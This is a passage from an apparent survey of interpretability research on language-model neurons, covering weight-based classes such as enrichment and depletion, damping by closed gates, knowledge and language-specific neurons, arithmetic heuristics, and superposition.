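Real neurons are rarely this pure. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the output's squared length lies along the direction the neuron reads. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine between input and output weights in GPT-2 rarely exceeds about 0.8 in absolute value, and the main cluster of neurons in gated models also lies well short of 1. Gerstner and Schütze chose the word "enrichment" for this reason. A neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes a vector with a cosine of 0.6 to it may be adding something related, such as "Dublin", rather than repeating "Ireland".

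### Results from twelve models

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, so they belong to a class other than orthogonal output. In layers 7 to 11 of 28, the share reaches about half. Across the whole model, more than 80% of the neurons that write along a direction they read are conditional enrichment neurons, so this class includes at least a fifth of the model's neurons.

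The full counts for OLMo-7B give a sense of how uneven the classes are:

| Class | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

The totals differ a lot between the two models: 45% of OLMo-7B's neurons write along a direction they read, compared with 25% in Llama. The arrangement by depth is more consistent. In all 12 gated models, conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, and the typical cosine between input and output weights peaks there. It then falls, and in the last few layers it drops below zero. (Older models without gates seem to have the reverse order.)

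A median below zero means that most neurons in those last layers write at least slightly against what they read, but few reach the −0.5 threshold for depletion neurons. The first layer differs between models, and some models, including OLMo, have a sizeable group of conditional depletion neurons in the middle of the network.

The gate and input weights are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, so these neurons combine two separate measurements of the residual stream. Pure enrichment and depletion are rare because they require a neuron's output weights to align strongly with both reading vectors, which is usually possible only when those two vectors resemble each other.

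### Double checking

A neuron's two reading vectors, its gate weights and input weights, can respond to the same concept even when they are perpendicular. For example, suppose the gate weights are (1, 0), the input weights are (0, 1), and the model represents a concept by the direction (1, 1). The two weight vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this arrangement double checking, because the neuron tests for one concept in two different ways.

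Perpendicular reading vectors make the neuron more precise. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron could fire strongly anywhere in the half of the plane where the first coordinate is positive. The stream (2, 0) would give an activation of Swish(2) × 2, or about 3.5, although it only partly matches the concept. With the perpendicular pair, the same stream gives 1.76 × 0 = 0, while (2, 2) still gives about 3.5. Strong positive activations occur only in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive.

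However, for (2, −2), the gate is open and the input product is negative, so the activation is −3.5 and the neuron subtracts its output weights. A double-checking neuron is therefore more selective about when it adds its output weights, but it also subtracts them for some inputs.

The gate in a double-checking neuron doesn't impose a separate condition, as "question" did in the rain example, although a researcher would naturally infer one from the perpendicular reading vectors. A neuron labelled "conditional" may therefore behave just like an unconditional one. If the neuron above wrote (1, 1), its output would align with both reading vectors and it would meet the thresholds for an enrichment neuron, although the ideal enrichment neuron has identical gate and input weights. Gerstner and Schütze call such mismatches atypical and count them separately. In OLMo-7B, atypical cases outnumber typical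 ones by 236 to 24 for enrichment and 604 to 243 for depletion.

The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges. One OLMo-7B neuron counts as conditional depletion because its gate and output weights have a cosine of −0.4992, and a difference of 0.0008 would have moved it to another class. More importantly, 0.5 is far above what chance would produce. The cosine between two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the width of OLMo-7B's stream, has a standard deviation of about 0.016. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 would therefore be labelled "orthogonal output" even though its cosine is about 25 standard deviations from zero.

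Many neurons do fall into this gap. Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines and found no cluster around zero, where truly orthogonal neurons would be. Many of the neurons labelled orthogonal were at the edges of clusters centred on positive or negative values. The six classes therefore divide a continuous spread at convenient points, and it would be too strong to claim that half or more of a model's neurons write something unrelated to what they read. The depth pattern also appears in the median cosine, so it doesn't depend on where the classes are divided.

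### What a closed gate does

A class based on weights describes what a neuron does when its gate is open. But Swish doesn't shut off completely. Its output falls to −0.28 when its argument is about −1.28, then returns towards zero as the argument decreases further. GELU dips only to −0.17. A neuron with a closed gate (w_gate · x is zero or less) therefore still multiplies its input by a small negative number, which reverses its action.

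Suppose the conditional enrichment neuron from the rain example reads a stream with 1 unit of rain and 1.28 units of question. Swish gives 1.00, so the neuron adds 1 unit of rain. If the question component is −1.28 instead, Swish gives −0.28 and the neuron removes 0.28 units of rain. The same weights can therefore strengthen or weaken rain, depending on the context. A depletion neuron does the opposite, removing what it reads when its gate is open and adding a little of it when the gate is closed.

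The gate and the input can each be positive or negative, giving four combinations. Older tools for inspecting neurons list the passages with the largest activations, which nearly always come from a positive gate. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show the strongest examples for each combination separately. For one depletion neuron in OLMo-7B, the examples that made the most sense came from a negative gate and a negative input, where the activation never exceeded 1.58. In other combinations, the same neuron's activation reached 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of its largest activations would have left those examples out.

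The recorded activations also show that the higher the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights, the less often its gate is open. Enrichment neurons therefore have closed gates much of the time, and in that state they weaken what they read. Each neuron's effect is small, but a model has many such neurons, and most of their gates are closed at any given token.

### Propose and reject

The effect of the many closed gates became important in a dispute about why layers partly cancel each other's outputs. Patrawala and colleagues, who had measured this cancellation between adjacent layers, proposed that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which can use attention to gather more context, removes the unsuitable ones.

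Their example is the token "202" in "1,808,202". One layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep "million" and cancel the other two. They call this the propose-and-reject hypothesis and say they didn't test it explicitly.

They based this on several observations of text generated by Llama 3.1 8B. At each token, they counted reversals, meaning pairs of adjacent layers with a cosine below −0.1. Newlines averaged 12.4 reversals and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, mostly had high counts. Counts also rose later in a document, by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context.

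They then scaled a layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size before the next layer read it. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer's output opposed it. This shows that the next layer is responding to what it receives, and that the two layers don't just happen to write in opposite directions.

The main evidence for selective rejection came from the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Patrawala and colleagues made the matrix symmetric and split it into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer fully cancels a small addition in that direction, 0 means it leaves the addition alone, and a positive value means it amplifies it. They looked at the 50 directions in which the previous layer's contribution was largest, which together accounted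 for at least 15% of its variance. Where layers cancelled each other, many of these directions had eigenvalues near −1 and a smaller group had values near 0.5. Where layers didn't cancel, most values were near 0. If the next layer had scaled everything down equally, the eigenvalues should have had a single peak, so they concluded that it erases some features and reinforces others.

However, the experiment only showed what the next layer does to the directions the previous layer wrote, without comparing this to what it does to other directions.

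### Damping by closed gates

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, supplied that comparison and traced the cancellation to individual neurons. Their first step was to remove the previous layer's contribution from the input of the next feed-forward layer and see what changed. This splits what the next layer writes along that contribution into three parts:

next layer's output along the previous contribution = A + C − D

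A is the part that comes from attention. C is what the feed-forward layer writes in that direction even when the previous contribution is missing from its input. D, called damping, is how much the contribution's presence reduces that output. The layers cancel when D exceeds A + C. The table gives averages over roughly the first eighth to five-eighths of each network, as fractions of the previous contribution's length.

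| Model | Type of neuron | A | C | D | A + C − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | gated | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | gated | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 |
| Mistral-7B | gated | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Pythia-160m | ordinary | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| GPT-2 | ordinary | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | +0.178 |
| OPT-1.3B | ordinary | 0.109 | 0.117 | −0.025 | +0.251 |

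Patrawala and colleagues reported two exceptions, GPT-2 and Phi. GPT-2 also damps the previous contribution, but its attention and feed-forward layers write enough in the same direction to outweigh the damping. Phi cancels weakly once a component that all tokens share is removed from its layers' contributions. The effect is also smaller than the first paper suggested. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the original code on Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine over these layers was −0.133, and only the strongest pairs were below −0.2.

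They next asked which neurons do the damping. They call a neuron strengthening if its output points even slightly along its input, and weakening if its output points even slightly against its input. This division is looser than enrichment and depletion because it uses only the sign of the alignment, with no threshold. It also accounts for the scale in the normalisation step. Strengthening neurons make up 53% to 91% of the neurons in the middle layers of the ten gated models they studied, and 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token.

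In all ten models, strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for most or all of the damping of the previous layer's contribution (71% to 140%). The figure can exceed 100% because strengthening neurons with open gates have the opposite effect. The remaining damping came mostly from weakening neurons with open gates.

A simplified layer shows how this can look like correction. Suppose the layer has one strengthening neuron for each dimension of the stream, each neuron reads and writes only its own dimension, and every gate is at the minimum of the Swish curve, about −0.28. Ignoring normalisation, each neuron removes 28% of what it reads, so the layer shrinks the whole stream by 28%, including whatever the previous layer wrote. Doubling the previous layer's contribution would double the amount removed from it. This resembles the result of Patrawala and colleagues' scaling experiment,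 even though this layer cannot distinguish good features from bad ones.

Real layers are less uniform, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether they damp the previous layer's contribution more than other directions. They compared the previous layer's contribution at the same token with that layer's contribution at a different token and with a random direction. In every gated model, the feed-forward layer damped the other token's contribution slightly more than the token's own. After they removed the components that all tokens share, the damping of the token's own contribution was within 9% of the damping of a random direction in nine of the ten models, and 20% higher in Phi-3-mini.

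They also repeated the eigenvalue test on Llama 3.1 8B. For the previous contribution, 37% of the top 50 directions had eigenvalues below −0.75 and 29% had values above 0.25, reproducing the two groups in the original result. For the contribution at another token, the shares were 41% and 16%. A layer can hardly be rejecting what the previous layer contributed at a different token, so the two groups of eigenvalues aren't good evidence of selective rejection.

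Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that a layer shrinks older contributions 90% to 95% as much as it shrinks the contribution of the layer just before it, as expected if it shrinks everything. The average cosine between layers two apart is still close to zero, because the layer in between has already removed part of the older contribution and attention has written more in the same direction. This explains why cancellation is concentrated in neighbouring layers, which had seemed to favour deliberate correction.

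### Retraining without the negative dip

Measurements like these can't prove that closed gates cause the cancellation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan therefore continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative part of Swish, until closed gates output exactly zero. They trained a control model the same way but left its activation function unchanged.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cosine between adjacent layers | Damping D | Loss |
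|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.184 | 0.336 | not reported |
| Negative part removed | +0.021 | −0.002 | 2.888 |
| Control | −0.170 | 0.320 | 2.723 |

The cancellation disappeared along with the negative part, and three runs with different batch orders gave nearly the same results. The model trained on another 118 million tokens after the removal was complete but didn't rebuild the damping through its open neurons. In a single retraining run, Llama-3.2-1B went from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in its control.

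The models got worse, with Qwen's loss 0.165 higher than the control's (an 18% increase in perplexity) and Llama's 0.341 higher. This could mean that the damping is useful, or that a model trained for trillions of tokens with one activation function needs a long time to adapt to another. Qwen's gap was still narrowing when training stopped. Small models with 51 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached almost the same loss with the negative part (3.441) as without it (3.439). But neither version had learned to cancel by the end of training, and the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 0.01.

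A milder intervention makes it less likely that general damage explains the result. When the researchers zeroed the half of the gate outputs that were closest to zero, without retraining, damping fell to 74–89% of its original level across the ten models, and the cosines rose in all of them. Randomly deleting enough open gate outputs to raise the loss by the same amount left damping almost unchanged.

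The cause appears well established for these two models, and the measurements suggest it holds for gated models of up to 8 billion parameters. It may not hold for all newer designs. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks. Its closed gates damp the previous contribution, but not enough to make its layers cancel. Gpt-oss-20b, another mixture-of-experts model, doesn't damp the previous contribution at all.

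### Inferring purpose from depletion

Dam and Gopalakrishnan estimate that a gated feed-forward layer writes against an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size, whatever the direction means. Finding that a layer writes against a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model is rejecting the feature as wrong or no longer useful. A researcher would also have to show that the layer opposes it more than it opposes comparable features in the same place.

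The propose-and-reject hypothesis could still be true in particular cases. The damping is an average, and individual directions vary widely, with layers amplifying between a fifth and a third of them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared whole contributions, not single features such as "thousand" and "million", and they note that testing single features would require a dictionary of features. The differences between tokens that Patrawala and colleagues found also need an explanation, which may or may not involve rejection. However, the general cancellation between layers is now only weak evidence that models propose features and then reject them.

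It also gives less support to the idea that token detectors free up room in the stream. Voita and colleagues' finding doesn't depend on it, because the OPT detectors use ReLU, which never outputs negative values, and they subtract the specific words that trigger them. OPT-1.3B also shows no general damping, so the detectors' subtraction can't be a by-product of it. But layers partly undoing each other in Llama or Qwen is no longer a reason to expect similar detectors there.

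The class names can mislead in a similar way. In Pythia-160m and GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates, a layer's damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights, as the word "depletion" suggests. In the gated models, it comes mainly from neurons classified by their weights as strengthening. A count of enrichment neurons in a gated model shows how many would strengthen a direction if their gates opened, but not how much strengthening occurs on ordinary text.

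Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the depth pattern arises because conditional enrichment neurons work out the properties of things mentioned in the text during the feature-engineering stage, while late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. The neurons' positions fit this explanation, but the paper included no ablations to test either part and left this for future work. Since the gates of enrichment neurons are mostly closed, any enriching would have to happen in the minority of cases in which they open. That is plausible, because an open gate has a much larger effect than a closed one, and a neuron that detects mentions of Ireland should be inactive most of the time. An ablation could check this by removing only the open-gate activations of these neurons and measuring whether the model recalls fewer facts, then doing the same for the closed-gate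 activations.

*Weakening Neurons* (2026), a follow-up by Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, studies neurons at the other end of the scale. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan's summary, weakening neurons strongly affect the model when their gate values are negative. In that state, a weakening neuron slightly reinforces what it reads. If much of its influence comes from that state, removing unneeded information can't be its only function.

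## Classifying neurons by the task that depends on them

The classes so far describe what a neuron reads, what it writes or how the two are related. They don't show whether a particular task depends on the neuron. To find that out, researchers can choose an ability, such as recalling capital cities or writing French, and look for the neurons whose removal damages it. Those neurons are grouped into a family regardless of their weights.

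An ability usually depends on neurons that do different things, and classifying neurons by task groups them together. For example, one neuron might detect French word endings while another promotes French articles. No test of weights would group these two, but the model writes worse French without either. Classifying by task also helps identify which neurons to change to remove or strengthen an ability. Removing enough neurons harms everything the model does, so the damage must be selective to show that a task depends on particular neurons.

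*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) provides recent evidence that neurons can be classified by the tasks that depend on them. For each of 46 tasks in six models, the researchers ablated the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the task, then tested the model on the other tasks. Ablating neurons chosen on one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, while those without the physical reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. The neurons for other domains were less selective than the language neurons.

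Ablating every neuron separately on every prompt takes a huge number of runs, so researchers often use attribution instead, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular output. Most versions rely on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each neuron's activation. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used attribution to look for neurons that express single facts. They studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". A neuron's score is

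score = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where ā is the neuron's actual activation, P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is fixed at a, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the slope all the way from zero to ā, because the slope at ā alone can mislead. If the probability is 0.4 at zero, climbs to 0.9 and then levels off before ā, the slope at ā is zero even though the neuron matters a lot. The integral gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is exactly the probability lost by zeroing that one neuron. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

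A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of the prompt and not to the fact, so they added a filter:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for the same fact.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score at least 20% as high as the top one.
3. Keep the neurons that pass for most of the prompts, starting with a cutoff of 70%.

The researchers then adjusted the last cutoff until each relation (such as "capital of") had between two and five neurons per fact on average. They chose this range in advance, so the final average of 4.13 doesn't show that BERT uses about four neurons per fact. For comparison, they ran the same procedure using each neuron's activation as its score.

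| | Gradient score | Activation as score |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| In common between two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| In common between two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling the activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes in probability are relative, so a fall of 29% takes an answer from 0.50 to about 0.35. This result is not fully independent evidence, because the score already measures what happens when a neuron is zeroed. The low overlap between relations and a test on sentences from the web are more informative. In that test, with the answer masked, the neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that had contained both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first. Dai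 and colleagues could also replace one answer with another by rewriting the neurons' output weights, but only 34.4% of the time.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu et al., 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, the method picked out one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones, so the neuron's effect seems to match word co-occurrence more closely than grammatical rules.

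Zeroing these neurons rarely changed the model's choice, overturning at most 5.2% of its preferences for the grammatical word across four sets of test sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on two other models in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. They conclude that the neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. This is a strong objection to the name "knowledge neuron" but a weaker one to treating these neurons as a family, because neurons that shift the probability of particular answers can still be a real group even if the rest of the model makes the final choice.

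*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) raises a different objection. Balogh ran the attribution method on the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. Eight neurons appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the prompts, whereas neurons that stored particular facts should differ between a fact about Paris and one about Jupiter. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely moved for two and fell for one. Balogh proposes that attention delivers the fact to the residual stream, while these neurons push the prediction towards common function words such as "the", which would mean that they route information rather than store it.

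The test covers one layer of one small model, and defenders of the original result could reply in several ways. The first is that the last layer is the wrong place to look. Balogh accepts earlier evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers, and *ACE* (2025) concludes that the final layers of Qwen3-8B mainly generate output and are not the main store of knowledge. However, Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, which weakens this reply somewhat.

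The two models also do different tasks. GPT-2 continues an unfinished sentence, and "the" or "a" could reasonably follow "The capital of France is". Neurons that favor function words are useful here, though they make "Paris" less likely. BERT fills in a blank using the text on both sides, so if the sentence ends right after the blank, a function word is a poor candidate. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

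The sign of the scores is another problem. By the formula, zeroing a neuron with a positive score lowers the right answer's probability. If zeroing 20 neurons raises it, either some had negative scores or their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. Balogh doesn't say whether the ranking ignored the sign. If it did, the 20 may include many neurons that suppress the answer, and the original method would have excluded those.

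Balogh also doesn't describe a filter across paraphrases, but adding one might not change much. A neuron that contributes to nearly every answer would pass this filter, since it would also contribute to every rewording. A filter that removed neurons with high scores on unrelated facts would be more useful.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) suggests that some neurons are tied to facts about a particular entity, meaning one person or thing. It looks for neurons that activate consistently across varied prompts about the same entity. In all seven models tested, these neurons were mostly in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing an entity's neuron erased the model's recall of facts about that entity but not about others. For most entities, activating the neuron was enough for the model to recall correct facts, even when the prompt didn't mention the entity. The causal evidence varied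 between model families and was clearest in Qwen.

Balogh's result is good evidence that a high attribution score doesn't prove a neuron stores a fact, at least in GPT-2's last layer. It doesn't overturn the finding that unrelated facts shared almost no neurons in BERT. Running both tests on every layer of the same model, with signed scores, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

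### Language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, select neurons by how often they are active in each language, then use ablation to check that the language depends on them. They ran models on Wikipedia text in seven languages and recorded p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active. For gated neurons, "active" means that the gate is open. They divided each p_k by the sum over all languages to get q_k, and calculated the entropy:

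entropy = −Σ q_k log q_k

A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has the maximum entropy, log 7, or about 1.95. If it is active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language, its entropy is about 0.75. Entropy doesn't depend on the overall level of activity, so a neuron with rates of 0.6% and 0.02% would get the same score. The researchers therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept those whose rate in at least one language exceeded a threshold (51.5% in LLaMA-2 70B).

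This left about 23,000 language-specific neurons out of the model's 2.29 million, spread over its 80 layers in a lopsided U shape. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that early layers convert each language into a shared representation and late layers convert it back into words. As evidence, they found that the model's representations of a text and its translations were most similar in the layers with few language-specific neurons.

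Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effect was less specific between related languages. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the rating of Spanish answers from 3.51 to 2.01, but zeroing the French neurons also lowered it to 2.29. The neurons could also be used to steer the model's output language. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text increased the share of answers in the right language from 40% to 99%.

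*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), from September, replaces the on/off count with the full range of gate values, including negative ones. For each neuron and pair of languages, it measures how much the two distributions of values overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_m(v)) dv

Here p_k(v) is the density of the value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions for languages k and m are identical and 0 if they never coincide. The method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and selects the neuron if every pair of languages from different groups is far enough apart. The neuron is called a single-language neuron if the smaller group contains one language, and a multi-language neuron otherwise.

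In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy method selected 4,587 neurons and the new method selected 2,972 single-language neurons. Only 989 were in both sets. To compare the two sets, the researchers replaced the activations of each language's neurons with their average over the other languages. The table shows the average increase in loss on Wikipedia text.

| Selected by | Neurons | Increase in target language | Increase in other languages |
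|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy method only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| New method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

Replacing the values of neurons chosen by the new method did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language, per neuron, as replacing those chosen by the old method. The new method picks neurons whose values differ most between languages, so replacement changes them the most, which could have biased the test in its favor. But changing random neurons by the same number of standard deviations did only about 1% as much damage.

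The new method classifies 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese as multi-language neurons, most of them shared only with Japanese. Replacing the few purely Chinese neurons barely affected performance in Chinese, but replacing the neurons shared only by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

For English, Tang and colleagues found only 836 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and speculated that a dominant language needs fewer. The newer work suggests that their entropy method missed some English neurons. Between 63% and 72% of the single-language English neurons have negative average gate values on English text, so a count of open gates can't detect them. Adjusting them moved the model from English into another language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for the English neurons that the entropy method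 found.

### Arithmetic heuristic neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching, replacing a single neuron's activation with its activation from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how far this moved the prediction from 158 towards 38. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, about 1.5% of each layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

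The researchers then sorted the important neurons by what activates them. One neuron is most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond to operands in a certain range, even numbers, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. A neuron gets a label if the prompts that most activate it match the pattern closely enough (the threshold is 0.6), and it can have several labels. The researchers labeled 91% of the important neurons this way. The approach is a hybrid because it selects neurons by their importance to the task, then divides them into types by the inputs that activate them.

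The model reaches an answer by combining many neurons, none of which identifies it alone. One neuron may make all results between 150 and 180 slightly more likely while another does the same for even numbers, so together they support 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they zeroed all neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall further because other types still support the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are human inventions, and a model might divide the work in ways that nobody thought to test.

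In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether these neurons keep their role when the same sum appears as symbols, a word problem or Python code. They used gradients to choose 2,000 candidates per layer in three Llama models, then ranked the candidates by exact patching. In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were important for addition in all three formats. Keeping only these shared neurons in the late feed-forward layers preserved most of the model's performance, and ablating them destroyed it.

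They also took problems the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. However, these late neurons already carry much of the answer, so copying them partly copies the answer. The repair shows that the formats share a way of producing the result, but the model may still work it out differently in each format.

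The neurons' types were less stable than their importance. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

| Operation | Same labels in all three formats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

This test is strict, because a neuron with three labels fails if it loses one. The sets of labels for any two formats overlapped by 0.75 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Most shared neurons therefore keep only part of their role across formats, so a type assigned on symbolic sums may not fully describe the same neuron in a word problem.

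### How the contrast shapes the family

Every method here compares the model's behaviour on a task with a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects which neurons qualify. Suppose a neuron raises the scores of all numbers whenever the prompt contains an arithmetic problem. It is equally active on "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", so patching its activation from one prompt into the other changes nothing, and the neuron scores zero. Setting its activation to zero might still ruin the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues' family therefore consists of neurons that distinguish one arithmetic problem from another, and leaves out some that the model needs for all of them.

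The score used to identify knowledge neurons has the opposite problem. It compares a neuron's actual activation with zero, so a neuron that helps with every answer can rank highly for each fact. Using each neuron's activation on an unrelated fact as the baseline would probably remove many of the neurons that recurred in Balogh's lists.

Language-specific neurons are identified by comparing activity across a set of languages. A neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 2% of tokens in the other five languages has an entropy of 1.03. Without Japanese, its entropy falls to 0.64 and it looks like a Chinese neuron. Tang and colleagues left Japanese out when they tested BLOOM, which had no Japanese training data, and they note that their method is relative to the languages included.

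Even a well-chosen set can't separate a language from everything associated with it, such as its script. When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, LLaMA-2 answered a question in a mixture of Traditional characters and English, so some of those neurons may be tied to the script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the entropy method, argues that language neurons generally tend to be tied to script. Comparing one language written in two scripts could help separate the neurons for the language from those for the script.

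Which neurons are selected also depends on the cutoffs. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the entropy method to programming languages and warns that it is "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Researchers usually decide in advance what share of neurons to select, so the size of a family is weak evidence of how many neurons an ability needs.

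In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid choosing tasks, partly because the neuron sets for predefined functions overlap considerably. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into groups at the same time, moving each one to the group where it most improves a score. The score is higher when neurons respond strongly to the texts in their group and when the groups are similar in size. In three Qwen2.5 models, the algorithm scored better than standard clustering methods. But the researchers still choose the texts and the number of groups. The algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one group, so the lack of overlap is not a finding about the model.

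## The view that neurons are the wrong unit to classify

Many interpretability researchers doubt the assumption behind every classification so far, that a neuron is a sensible thing to label. They think a model represents concepts as directions that combine many neurons, and that most neurons therefore help represent several unrelated concepts. If so, a family of neurons groups together fragments of concepts, and its label describes only part of what each member does.

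### Polysemantic neurons

Doubts about treating neurons as the basic unit began with image models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes an early study that found neurons responding to "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggested that neurons may not be the right units of meaning. Researchers now call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that neurons with one clear meaning seem especially rare in large language models.

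They argue that this happens because text has far more properties worth representing, which they call features, than a layer has neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore give each feature its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one feature's presence slightly changes the readings for others. This does little harm when features are sparse, because two rare features seldom appear together. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

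### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, and the model has to store three features, A, B and C. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their vectors add up. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

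| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present. When two are present, each reading falls by half, and when all three are present, they cancel out. If each feature independently appears 1% of the time, two or more coincide on only 0.03% of inputs, so the scheme nearly always works. If each appears half the time, the scheme fails on half of all inputs.

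Neither neuron has a single meaning, because neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 is positive for B and negative for C. Anyone who labelled the neurons separately would miss that the layer stores three clean features.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and rebuild them:

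x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

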